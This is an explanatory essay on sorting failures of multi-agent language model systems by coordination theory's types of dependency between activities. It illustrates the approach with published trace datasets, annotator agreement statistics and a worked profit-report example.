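# Classifying failures in multi-agent language model systems by type of dependency

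## Multi-agent language model systems and how their failures are recorded

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several language model agents work on one task and pass text to each other. An agent here means a large language model with instructions, a working memory and tools, which acts in steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls the software around the model scaffolding. The scaffolding turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the result to the model as new input. The agent then plans, acts and reads again until it stops. Its working memory is often just the text that fits into the model's input, so an agent can lose earlier instructions as that space fills.

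One agent of this kind can already book a trip or debug a program. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), gives the usual argument for adding more agents, which is that as a task grows longer and more varied, the instructions for its different parts begin to conflict and the parts compete for room in the same memory. Dividing the task gives each agent shorter instructions and lets some of the work run in parallel. Other divisions reflect the structure of the organisation more than the task. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose personnel, IT and finance departments each automate their own work. A new hire needs a contract, an account and a place on the payroll, so the departments' agents have to interact whether or not anyone planned a team.

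The benefits are less certain than this suggests. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% in popular open-source systems running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are now old, but the traces from these systems are still the largest public collection of multi-agent failures with consistent labels.

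### Common arrangements

In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order and each builds on what the previous ones produced. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, works this way. Its designers wrote the operating procedures of different company roles into the agents' prompts, and the work moves along an assembly line of roles that includes a coder and a verifier. The weakness of a pipeline is that an early mistake carries through to later agents. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as "105K units", and the purchasing agent after it places rush orders for material to match.

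Other systems have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system for web and file tasks, has an orchestrator and four workers: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs terminal commands. Workers in such a system generally do not see the full task, so a poor split by the orchestrator affects all of their work. HyperAgent, a system for software engineering, has a slightly looser arrangement in which a planner posts subtasks to queues, and several workers can take them and run at the same time.

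Peer agents coordinate by sending messages, with no agent directing them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark, tests this arrangement. Two agents each add one feature to their own isolated copy of the same code repository. They cannot see each other's edits and can communicate only through messages, which enter the recipient's input at the next step. At the end, the evaluation software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are designed to be compatible, but they usually touch the same code, so the agents need to coordinate their changes.

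### What a trace contains

A trace is the log of the messages, tool calls and outputs in one run. Nearly everything researchers know about multi-agent failures comes from reading traces, and the quality of the log limits what they can find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. For each run, it includes the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design. For each step, it includes which agent acted, the complete input that agent received, its output, and the raw log of any tool it called.

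If an agent answers the wrong question, a reader who sees only the agents' outputs cannot tell whether it misread its instructions or received bad ones. Who&When, an older dataset of 184 failed runs, records mostly outputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of those runs a developer could not reliably work out what had gone wrong. In their own data, removing the inputs lowered the accuracy of an automated search for the faulty step from 30% to 19%.

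Some failures happen outside the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw text of the same dataset and found that in 26 of the 58 runs of Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had shut down the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the dataset's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

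### What a failure label can name

A failure is a run that does not meet its task's objective, a definition Cemri and colleagues also use. In CooperBench, a run fails if the merged code does not pass both sets of tests. In a question-answering task, it fails if the answer is wrong or missing. A run in which agents make mistakes but still reach the right answer is not a failure. Wang and colleagues found one such run and excluded it from their statistics.

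Classifying a failed run is harder than recognizing that it failed, because a label can refer to four different things: the visible symptom, the stage at which it appears, the responsible agent, or the underlying cause. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, a supervisor agent works with a phone agent that knows usernames must have a certain format. The phone agent does not mention the format and the supervisor does not ask, so repeated login attempts fail, and so does the task. The visible symptom is the repeated failed login, which appears in the middle of the run rather than during the set-up or the final check. The responsible agent is the phone agent, at the message where it left out the format, though one could also make a case against the supervisor. The underlying cause is that the supervisor did not receive information it needed from the phone agent.

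The symptom of a failure can appear long after the error that caused it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the final symptom as the mismatch observable at the end of a run, and warn that it may only be a consequence of something earlier. Wang and colleagues measured this gap in 95 failed runs. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared later by a median of 67% of the run's length. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but misplacing the error or symptom by a few steps would not explain a gap this large.

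A failure can originate in one stage and appear in another, so labeling it by stage can be ambiguous. Cemri and colleagues assign each of the 14 failure modes in their taxonomy, MAST, to one or more stages before, during or after execution. They note that "system design" failures occur during execution but often stem from choices made beforehand.

Responsibility has the most exact definition. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Who&When, sets *Z* to 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if replacing agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run follow from there, changes *Z* from 1 to 0. If several pairs qualify, the earliest counts. The annotators judged from the log what a correction would have changed, without rerunning anything.

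Even so, the definition leaves room for choice. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the invention is the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they would blame the verifier. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, and placed it before the human-labelled decisive step in 37 of 88 runs. The three groups ask different questions about the same log, and none of the answers explains why the agent acted as it did.

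Causes are difficult to label because, as Cemri and colleagues point out, the same missing information can mean that one agent withheld it, that another ignored it, or that it was lost from an agent's memory. Khatua and colleagues therefore listed symptoms and causes separately. A language model sorted the failed CooperBench runs into ten symptoms, such as overlapping work or unanswered questions. To identify causes, the researchers read 50 traces by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) gave each of 385 faults from public code repositories a fault type, a symptom and a root cause. *ASCon* (2026), a method for tracing failures automatically, divides the problem into who, when and why, but it uses a failure mode as the "why". A mode such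 as MAST's "step repetition" describes what the agents did without explaining why they did it.

### Human annotators and model judges

Reading traces is slow. The 150 traces from which Cemri and colleagues built MAST averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Zhang and colleagues needed about 84 hours of expert time for 184 runs. Each of their three experts was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three settled the uncertain labels by discussion.

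Many studies therefore use a language model as a judge. The model receives the trace and a set of definitions, often with a few worked examples, and returns the labels. Its reliability depends on what the label identifies. The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%. With full traces, Chen and colleagues reached 65.9% for the agent and 30.3% for the step. A typical mistake is to pick the step where the error appeared instead of the step that caused it. This accounted for 47.4% of the 173 errors that *AgentTrace* (2026) analyzed from a model asked for the root cause of a failure.

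Researchers usually report the reliability of labels as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, two people might each read the same 100 traces and mark whether the agents repeated a step they had already finished.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 10 | 5 |
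| First annotator: no | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 traces. But each of them answered "yes" only 15 times, so a good deal of this agreement would have come about anyway. If both had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "yes" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of traces and on "no" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which makes 74.5% together. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible beyond chance:

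κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. If a second annotator answered "no" for every trace, they would agree with the first on 85 traces, but kappa would be 0.

Accuracy alone overstates a judge's performance when most failure modes are absent from most traces. The model judge of Cemri and colleagues at first matched the human experts on 89% of labels, with a kappa of 0.58. Worked examples raised these figures to 94% and 0.77, but the judge still missed nearly a quarter of the failure modes that the experts had marked. The experts' agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.88 after several rounds of discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions. Discussion of this kind greatly improves agreement. Two annotators in the study by Shah and colleagues had a kappa of 0.32 when they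 first decided which repositories counted as agent software, and 0.83 after they had refined the criteria.

A high kappa shows that annotators apply a label consistently, but they can agree perfectly on a label that names a symptom rather than a cause.

### The solo baseline

Researchers can learn something about the cause of a failure without reading any traces by giving one agent the whole workload that several agents had divided. The result is called the solo baseline. If the failure persists, the task was probably too hard for the model, but if it disappears, it came from the division of work. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the comparison should use success rates over many runs.

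On CooperBench, pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. *Relic* (2026) cites runs of the benchmark with the newer GPT-5.5 in which agents working as plain peers again did worse than a single agent, but a team with a lead agent and shared notes did better than the single agent. Dividing the work therefore does not always reduce performance, and the effect depends on how the agents manage the division.

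Comparing a multi-agent system with a single agent can mislead if the single agent has more information, as it often does. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), agents that split a coding task scored 25 to 39 percentage points below a single agent, but the single agent could see code that set up the data structures, which the others had to guess. In a further experiment, coordination accounted for 16 to 20 points of the gap and the missing information for 11 to 15.

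In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by splitting puzzles such as mazes and timetables into two partial views and giving one to each of two agents, which then had to talk. As a control, they gave both views to a single agent, which kept 93% to 99% of the score it reached with the whole puzzle. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss appeared only when the views were divided between two agents. The puzzles were artificial and the study tested only pairs of agents, but its design separates the difficulty of collaborating from that of combining information more cleanly than any other of its kind.

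*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) adds two cautions. A fair comparison gives a single agent and a team the same computing budget, because repeated attempts by one strong agent can achieve much of what a team seems to add. A task that one agent already solves cannot show the benefits of dividing the work, but it can still show the drawbacks, which are what matter for studying failures.

The baseline doesn't show a developer which part of the division went wrong. Two agents that overwrite each other's code and two agents that never exchange a username format both fall short of the solo result, but they need different repairs. Liao and colleagues come closer by linking each step of a trace to the later steps that use its output, then following an error back along those links. However, they had to treat agents stuck in a loop separately, because such loops need not follow any path of information.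 In coordination theory, a line of research on how people and machines organise joint work, these links are one of several types of dependency between activities. Would a developer learn more from sorting failures by the type of dependency that nobody managed than by symptom or stage?

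## Coordination theory and its types of dependency

Coordination theory is a framework for describing how separate pieces of work constrain each other and how people or machines manage those constraints. It grew out of research on software for group work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1980s. Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston wanted a framework that would apply well beyond offices, because economists, computer scientists and organisation researchers were studying coordination, often without knowing of each other's work.

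*What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work* (Malone and Crowston, 1990) starts from a dictionary definition of coordination as "working together harmoniously". That covers almost everything a group does, so the paper adds a narrower definition, which covers only how a group handles the ways its activities depend on each other. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994), a survey of the field, shortens this to "managing dependencies between activities", which means that activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination.

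An activity can be as large as everything a factory division does or as small as the work at one station on its assembly line. Malone and Crowston say there is no single right way to draw these boundaries. They call whoever or whatever performs an activity an actor, so a language model agent is an actor. Their earliest definition of coordination required at least two actors, but they had dropped that condition by 1990. One person who both designs and makes a part still has to finish the design first. Similarly, when one agent does a whole task, as in the solo baseline, the task's dependencies remain, but they are all in one working memory, where the agent can often manage them without sending a message.

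### Activities, not actors

Most earlier research on organisations placed dependencies between people, departments or firms. In the best-known scheme, published in 1967, James Thompson described three kinds of interdependence. In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes to the whole without relying directly on the others. In sequential interdependence, one unit needs what another produces, and in reciprocal interdependence, each needs what the other produces. Thompson ranked the three types by strength and matched them with standard rules, plans and mutual adjustment, respectively, so the type of interdependence can also be used to predict how much coordination a group needs.

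In *A Taxonomy Of Organizational Dependencies and Coordination Mechanisms*, also from 1994, Crowston tried this scheme on a minicomputer manufacturer where he had studied how engineers fixed software bugs. The programmers all contributed code to one product, which is pooled interdependence, and they occasionally relied on each other's work, which is sequential or reciprocal interdependence. This description was accurate but not very useful, because he couldn't use it to work out how else the company could organise the work, or what information two dependent programmers needed to exchange and when.

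Crowston therefore followed researchers in artificial intelligence, who had analysed dependencies between activities. The advantage is that the analysis still holds when the work is reassigned. Suppose a bug requires changes to two modules of a program. If each engineer specialises in one module, two engineers have to coordinate their changes. If the engineers are generalists, one of them can make both. Reassigning the work affects which engineers depend on each other, but the two changes have to work together in either case.

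The same applies to the failed login that Cemri and colleagues describe. Logging in requires a username in the right format, whichever agent knows that format. If a developer merged the supervisor and the phone agent into one, the login would still require the right format, but no agent would have to tell another what it is.

Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in their ten-year retrospective *Coordination Theory*, give a further reason for preferring their definition. It states why coordination is needed, while several older definitions describe the result of good coordination, such as the "harmonious adjustment" of individual efforts. This helps in studying failures, because a reader can look for a dependency in the trace, while saying that a failed run lacked harmony only restates that it failed.

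The contrast with Thompson comes partly from how later researchers used his work. Malone, Crowston and colleagues (1999), in *Tools for inventing organizations*, point out that Thompson traced interdependence to the flow of work, and that researchers only gradually came to treat it as a relation between departments. Even so, his categories describe who relies on whom but leave out what the tasks share. Two agents that draw on one budget and two agents that write chapters of one report could both count as pooled, although they need quite different kinds of coordination.

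### The types in the 1994 survey

Malone and Crowston list four main types of dependency in their survey and give examples of coordination mechanisms for each. A coordination mechanism is the extra work or rule that manages a dependency.

A shared-resource dependency exists when several activities need the same limited resource, such as money, storage space or someone's time. If three workers need one machine, they can use it in order of arrival or priority, have fixed time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for the machine. All these mechanisms also apply to assigning tasks, a special case in which the scarce resource is the time of the people or machines that could do the work. In one bidding scheme from the early 1980s, a computer on a network announces a task, other computers reply with their qualifications and availability, and the first computer awards the task to one of them.

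Malone and a colleague modelled several mechanisms for assigning tasks, and found that central assignment required little coordination but was vulnerable to the failure of a processor. Decentralised bidding was much less vulnerable but required more coordination.

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies the 1990 version of the theory to people who work with teams of AI agents. One of its cases is a project whose steps, such as planning, coding and testing, share a single budget. An agent can divide the money itself, or it can estimate only how much quality each amount would buy at each step and leave the division to a conventional optimisation algorithm. The dependency is the same in both arrangements, but in the paper's experiments the algorithm preserved more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have given, and its advantage grew as the budget became tighter.

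In a producer–consumer dependency, one activity makes something that another uses. Malone and Crowston divide this into three parts:

- Usability means that the product has to suit the activity that receives it. Producers can follow a standard, ask the users what they need, or involve them in the design.
- Transfer means that the product has to get from one activity to the other. For physical goods this is transport, and for information it is communication. A stock of finished items between the two activities can absorb differences in pace.
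- Precedence, which the survey calls a prerequisite constraint, means that the producer has to finish before the consumer can begin. Someone has to notify the consumer, or a schedule has to keep the activities in order, often with some tracking of late work.

Simultaneity constraints require activities to happen at the same time, as in a meeting, or forbid them from doing so. Malone and Crowston's example of the second kind is two computer processes that update one bank balance. Suppose the balance is 100, and one process adds 50 while the other adds 20. If both read the balance before either writes, each works from 100, and the final balance is 150 or 120 instead of 170. Simultaneity constraints are managed through scheduling and synchronization, which restricts the order in which the steps of the two processes can run.

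A task–subtask dependency holds between a goal and the activities meant to achieve it together. Usually someone chooses the goal first and then divides it into activities. A company can divide its work by function, product, customer or region, and a programmer divides a program into subroutines. The dependency can also form from the bottom up, when several people notice that what they are already doing could serve a new goal.

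Malone and Crowston did not regard this list as complete. They also mention two divisions of a company that serve the same customer, so the conduct of one affects the reputation of the other. In another example, colleagues who want to buy a rug for their office must agree on its colour rather than how to share it, and none of the four types quite covers that.

### Usability, transfer and precedence in a restaurant

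Crowston and colleagues illustrate this kind of analysis with a restaurant that cooks to order. Cooking produces a meal and eating consumes it, so the two activities have a producer–consumer dependency, which the waiter's job is largely to manage. Taking the order manages usability, because the customer can choose a suitable dish and the kitchen can sometimes adapt it. Carrying the plate to the table manages transfer. Precedence needs hardly any work, since the customer waits for the food.

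Each part can fail separately. The kitchen may cook the wrong dish, the right dish may end up at the wrong table, or the dish may go cold on the counter because the waiter didn't know it was ready.

A coordination mechanism is itself an activity, and it can have dependencies of its own. A waiter's work, for example, introduces a dependency on the kitchen, because serving can only start when cooking has finished. If the waiter finds out too late that a dish is ready, it goes cold. The waiter can keep checking, or the kitchen can notify the waiter, as restaurants have done with shouting cooks, bells, numbered lights and pagers. Similarly, when one agent messages another that a file is ready, the message has to reach the right agent, in a form the agent can use, before the agent starts work that relies on the file.

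Writing down the dependencies makes it easier to think of other ways to manage them. Runners can carry the plates so that waiters stay with the customers. Waiters can enter orders on a terminal, or customers can enter their own, as they did in one internet café where people ordered coffee and cakes through a website. The dependency between cooking and eating is the same in all of these restaurants.

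### Deriving the types from resources

The survey's four types are a collection of common cases. Crowston instead derived his types from a simple model of action used in planning research. In this model, every activity has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which hold once it has finished. For example, an engineer fixing a bug must first know what the bug is and have access to the source code, and the effect is a patch. Crowston treats preconditions and effects as resources, along with tools, materials and the actors themselves. He assumes that two activities can depend on each other only through a resource they have in common.

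Write pre(*A*) for the resources that activity *A* needs and eff(*A*) for those it produces or changes. Two activities *A* and *B* can then overlap in three ways:

- pre(*A*) ∩ pre(*B*) ≠ ∅: both need the same resource, which gives a shared-resource dependency.
- eff(*A*) ∩ pre(*B*) ≠ ∅: *A* produces or changes something *B* needs, which gives a producer–consumer dependency.
- eff(*A*) ∩ eff(*B*) ≠ ∅: both produce or change the same thing, which gives a common-output dependency.

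How to manage a resource that several activities need depends on two of its properties. It is shareable if several activities can use it at once, and reusable if one activity can use it after another has finished. Information is both, so two engineers can read the same bug report without conflict. A test machine is reusable but not shareable, so its users have to take turns. Raw material is neither, so waiting does not help, and someone has to get more or give up one of the activities.

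The producer–consumer dependency also has a harmful form, in which one activity destroys what another needs. Planning researchers call this clobbering. On a building site, for instance, installing one piece of equipment can block the access workers need to install the next. The remedy is to change the order or add a step that restores what was lost.

Common output is one of the three main types of dependency in Crowston's taxonomy, though the survey's table has no row for it. He distinguishes three cases. In the first, both activities produce the same thing, as when two customers report the same bug and the company is about to fix it twice. In the company he studied, staff checked each report against a database of known problems and reused any existing solution. Crowston sees duplication partly as an opportunity. It is also a milder problem than most, because if nobody notices it, the bug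 still gets fixed and the company only wastes some work.

Outputs overlap when two activities determine different aspects of one thing, as when the engineers responsible for two modules both shape the interface between them. The engineers have to negotiate an interface that works for both modules. If they don't, the product may fail even if each module works by itself. Outputs conflict when no single result can satisfy both activities. Someone then has to drop one activity or schedule the two so that their effects don't have to hold at the same time.

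These cases are common in software written by several agents. Khatua and colleagues list overlapping work among the symptoms in CooperBench, but it would be hard to classify using only the survey's table.

The derivation does not always give a single answer. Crowston considers two engineers who both want to change the same module. Both need the module and both alter it, so their tasks overlap in preconditions as well as in effects. If one treats the module as a common output, the engineers should agree on a version that contains both changes. If one treats it as a resource that only one person can use at a time, they should take turns. Both descriptions are correct, so two people could assign the same failure to different types without either having misread the trace.

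Sometimes the problem is making sure that a dependency exists. Two designers who work on parts of one product should use the same version of the overall design. In Crowston's terms, they have to choose their resources so that they share one. He calls this very hard, and each solution he lists has a drawback. The designers can destroy every outdated copy, check the status of the design or make a new copy before each use, or accept some disagreement and repair it later. Agents that work on separate copies of a code repository face much the same problem.

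Two of the survey's types disappear in this scheme. Crowston replaces simultaneity constraints with larger activities that need several resources at once. For example, when several people must attend a meeting at the same time, their attendance becomes one activity, "hold meeting", which needs all of them. He concedes that this can group activities unnaturally. If two activities must not happen at the same time, the reason is normally a resource they cannot both use, so that case falls under shared resources.

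He treats the task–subtask relation as a matter of choosing activities whose effects achieve the goal, and counts integrating the results as one more subtask. He does not give the relation its own type because the same mechanisms would apply either way and fewer types are simpler. That is sensible for designing a process, but less so for classifying failures. Subtasks can fit together perfectly and still leave out part of the original goal, and a classification that only compares subtasks with each other would miss this failure.

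### Flow, sharing and fit

Malone and colleagues reduced the types to three in their work on the Process Handbook, an online collection of descriptions of business processes. Flow is their name for the producer–consumer dependency, whose three parts amount to having the right thing in the right place at the right time. Sharing occurs when several activities use one resource. Fit occurs when several activities jointly produce one, as when different engineers design a car's engine, transmission and body. Their examples of ways to manage fit are Boeing's simulations of a whole aircraft and Microsoft's daily build, which assembled its programmers' current work into a running program.

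The three lists correspond as follows.

| Malone and Crowston, survey | Crowston | Malone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources, including task assignment | Shared resource | Sharing |
| Producer–consumer: usability, transfer, prerequisite | Producer–consumer | Flow: right thing, right place, right time |
| No row | Common output: same, overlapping or conflicting | Fit |
| Simultaneity constraints | One activity that needs several resources at once, or a resource that cannot be shared | No separate type |
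| Task–subtask | Choice of activities whose effects achieve the goal | No separate type |

Common output corresponds only loosely to fit. Fit describes parts that belong together, like the engine and body of a car. It applies less naturally when two people have each designed the same engine, a case Crowston's scheme covers explicitly. Since agents often repeat each other's work, his scheme is more useful for studying their failures.

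Malone and colleagues propose as a working hypothesis that every other dependency is a special case or a combination of these three. They don't try to prove it, and it would be hard to refute, because with enough ingenuity one can describe almost any relation between activities in terms of some resource. The "hold meeting" example shows that such a description can be possible but unnatural. In their retrospective, Crowston and colleagues returned to the survey's original table for the sake of continuity and wrote that Crowston's derivation had led to nearly the same types. That understates the difference, since the derivation added one type and absorbed two. They need the extra type when they analyze software requirements, because a change to one feature of a large system can break another feature that a different team maintains. They borrow the word "fit" for this.

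There is a good case for keeping all five rows of the table when sorting failures. An analyst who finds a simultaneity constraint or a task–subtask dependency in a trace learns something specific about what to repair, even if both types are reducible in principle.

### Whether it is a theory

Critics often object that coordination theory is not a theory, because it states no laws and makes no predictions. Its founders, Malone and Crowston, partly agreed. In 1994 they used the word "theory" "with some hesitation" and described the field as a collection of analogies, scattered results and partial frameworks. Crowston wrote in the same year that a taxonomy is not in itself a theory.

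By 2005 Crowston and colleagues had replied more fully, arguing that theories consist of concepts as well as laws, and that researchers need the concepts to know what data to look for. They call coordination theory a "pattern model", the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's term for an explanation that shows how something fits a known pattern. For example, a restaurant with food going cold on the counter and a software team that hasn't noticed a finished patch both have a producer–consumer dependency whose precedence part nobody is managing. Someone who recognizes the pattern can draw on mechanisms that have worked elsewhere.

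This is a fair account of what the framework can do, but it does not answer the more serious part of the objection. The paper concedes that the theory is hard to test in its present form, and that most applications have assumed its mechanisms are general without checking. It also reviews how 232 publications used the theory. About half only mentioned it, and just over a quarter used only its definition of coordination. Only 46 made some use of the types of dependency, and Malone and his associates had written 11 of those. Although the framework has long been popular, few researchers have used the types, and even fewer have tried to show that they are wrong.

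Crowston makes one claim that resembles a law. If a dependency causes a coordination problem, he writes, then some mechanism is necessary to manage it. Applied to agents, this would mean that runs with an unmanaged dependency tend to fail. The claim can become circular, because an analyst who knows that a run failed can nearly always find an unmanaged dependency, and one who knows that it succeeded can find something to call a mechanism. It avoids this circularity only if the analyst identifies the dependencies from the task and the design of the system before seeing how the run ended.

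### What the mechanisms rely on

A lock, a schedule or a notification works only if the actors can communicate and make decisions. In 1990 Malone and Crowston described this as a series of layers. Coordination usually requires a group decision, such as who will do which activity. To reach one, the members have to communicate about the options. Communication requires a common language and a way to deliver messages, and both require the actors to perceive the same objects, such as entries in a shared database.

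The founders did not analyze these lower layers in the same detail. Malone and Crowston note that communication can be described as a producer–consumer dependency for information, but they treat it and group decision making separately because nearly all coordination involves them. Crowston and colleagues say that in practice their analyses set both aside, along with the development of shared understanding, although groups can have problems with any of the three. Coordination theory assumes that the actors already understand their situation in the same way. To study teams that write software requirements, Crowston and a co-author had to add a second theory to explain how such an understanding develops.

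Malone and Crowston also wrote in 1994 that the incentives of a program module are easy to describe and entirely under the programmer's control. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that this is no longer so clear with AI agents, whose response to incentives depends on how developers trained them. An agent may fail to follow a sensible assignment.

These omissions matter for classifying failures because agents often have a coordination mechanism and fail anyway. In CooperBench, for example, agents often disregarded what their partner had announced. Their code changes depended on each other, and a notification was a reasonable way to manage this dependency. The type of dependency identifies what the two agents had to coordinate, but not why one of them ignored the message.

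## How to sort a failure by its dependency

A useful label for a failure includes both the dependency between activities and what went wrong in managing it, because agents can have a coordination mechanism and still fail. To find both, an analyst lists the activities and resources in the trace, looks for the dependency whose requirements the run did not meet, and checks what the agents or their developers did to manage it.

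### Listing activities and resources

Suppose a user asks for a company's profit by region, in euros and excluding sales of returned goods. An orchestrator divides the work among three agents, which get their data from an online accounting service.

| Activity | Done by | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the task | Orchestrator | The user's request | Three assignments |
| Calculate revenue | Sales agent | Assignment, sales records, region table, calls to the service | Revenue by region |
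| Calculate costs | Cost agent | Assignment, cost records, region table, calls to the service | Costs by region |
| Write the report | Writer | Assignment, revenue, costs | Profit by region |

The service allows 80 calls in total. The sales agent and the cost agent each need 50, including 20 to fetch the region table, which lists the shops in each region.

The analyst needs the system's configuration as well as the trace, because some resources, such as the call limit, may not appear in the trace until a call fails. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) propose a way to record much of the list automatically. They define a task's footprint as everything it reads and writes, including files, outside databases and the agent's own working memory. Nobody can know in advance what an agent will read, so they suggest recording whatever it receives as input or through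 its tools. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

This would show that the writer depends on the sales agent, but not that the figures are in the wrong currency. It would also miss an instruction that never reached an agent, because an agent leaves no record of something it didn't read. The analyst therefore also has to compare the trace with the original task.

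The analyst should make the list before looking at how the run ended, to avoid hindsight bias. The list can still be short. Crowston cites Herbert Simon's observation that most things are only weakly connected to most others, so a tolerable description needs to include only a small fraction of the possible interactions.

### Finding the dependency

Suppose the finished report gives the northern region a profit of €30,000. The correct figure is €20,000, because revenue there was €100,000 without returns and costs were €80,000.

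The sales agent may have delivered its figure in dollars. At $1.10 to the euro, revenue was $110,000, and the writer subtracted 80,000 from 110,000 as if both were euros. This is a producer–consumer failure of usability, because the writer received a figure it could not use as it was.

Alternatively, the orchestrator may have dropped "excluding returns" from the sales agent's assignment. If returned goods add €10,000 to revenue, the report shows the same €30,000, so the wrong number alone isn't enough to tell which failure occurred. In this case the sales agent followed its assignment and gave its figure in euros, but the subtasks together no longer answered the user's question, which makes this a task–subtask failure.

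The same small project has several other dependencies that can cause trouble:

- If the writer starts before the costs arrive and fills the gap with an estimate, the failure is one of precedence.
- Both the sales agent and the cost agent fetch the region table, so they have a common-output dependency. By itself, this duplication is waste rather than failure.
- Together the two agents need 100 calls and have 80. This is a shared-resource dependency, and whichever agent makes the 81st call can't finish.
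- If the accounting data changes all the time, the two agents should read it at the same moment, which is a simultaneity constraint. Otherwise, an order entered between the two readings might add to costs but not to revenue.

### What went wrong with its management

Once the analyst has found the dependency, the failure has three possible explanations: nobody recognized the dependency, the mechanism for managing it was missing or unsuitable, or the agents carried out a suitable mechanism badly.

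In the dollar example, the orchestrator may have asked for "revenue" and "costs" without anyone thinking about currency. Crowston points out that actors have to identify a dependency before they can manage it, and that engineers spend some effort working out who needs to hear about a change. Agents may not know that the others exist. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies coding agents in this position, which handle separate requests in the same code and make changes that conflict in behaviour. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem among agents that do know each other. One has a tool that another needs, but neither realises that they should coordinate, and the task stalls.

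The orchestrator may instead have noticed the two currencies and done nothing about them, or added a check that only confirms that each figure is a number. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a way to coordinate coding agents in production, gives a more realistic case of an unsuitable mechanism. A reviewer approves a change, and the code it is based on is then updated. The approval is now out of date because it checked usability only for the version the reviewer saw.

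Finally, the sales agent may have delivered dollars even though the orchestrator asked for euros. In that case, the mechanism was suitable, but the agent did not follow it.

To tell an unsuitable mechanism from one that agents carried out badly, the analyst can ask whether the run would still have failed if every agent had followed the mechanism exactly. If so, the mechanism was unsuitable. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code, a coding agent that can start further agents, had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line program. After 17.5 minutes it distributed 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish before combining and testing their work. It assumed a limit of two hours for the sub-agents, so the run ended while it was still waiting, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. The plan, including its two-hour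 limit, was unsuitable because a main agent that followed it exactly would still have missed the deadline.

It is harder to tell whether nobody recognized a dependency or somebody did and took no action, because an agent may notice a problem without writing it down. In practice, "not recognized" can only mean that neither the trace nor the system's design contains any sign that someone noticed.

### Which parts are published

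The first part of this procedure, listing activities, dependencies and mechanisms, follows the restaurant analysis published by Crowston and colleagues. They used it to find other ways of organising the work, not to explain failures. Four of the five dependency types come from Malone and Crowston's survey, and the fifth, common output, comes from Crowston. The three states and the tie-breaking rules below are inferences from the theory and have no published source.

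As of December 2026, no published taxonomy appears to sort the failures of language model agents by these types of dependency. Qi and colleagues group the existing classifications by system structure, stage of execution and causal lifecycle, but not by type of dependency.

The closest match is *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026), which applies the survey's four types to tasks for people and agents. To determine when a task needs coordination for a correct result, Ju uses a criterion from distributed computing, under which agents can work without coordination if new information never invalidates earlier conclusions. By this criterion, shared resources need full coordination, producer–consumer dependencies need only the right order, and task–subtask dependencies need none. Ju presents this correspondence between dependency types and coordination needs as useful but not exact.

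A map of coordination needs can't serve as a map of failures, because its entry for task–subtask dependencies assumes that the subtasks are the right ones. In the profit report, the agents could work in any order without contradicting each other and still include the returns.

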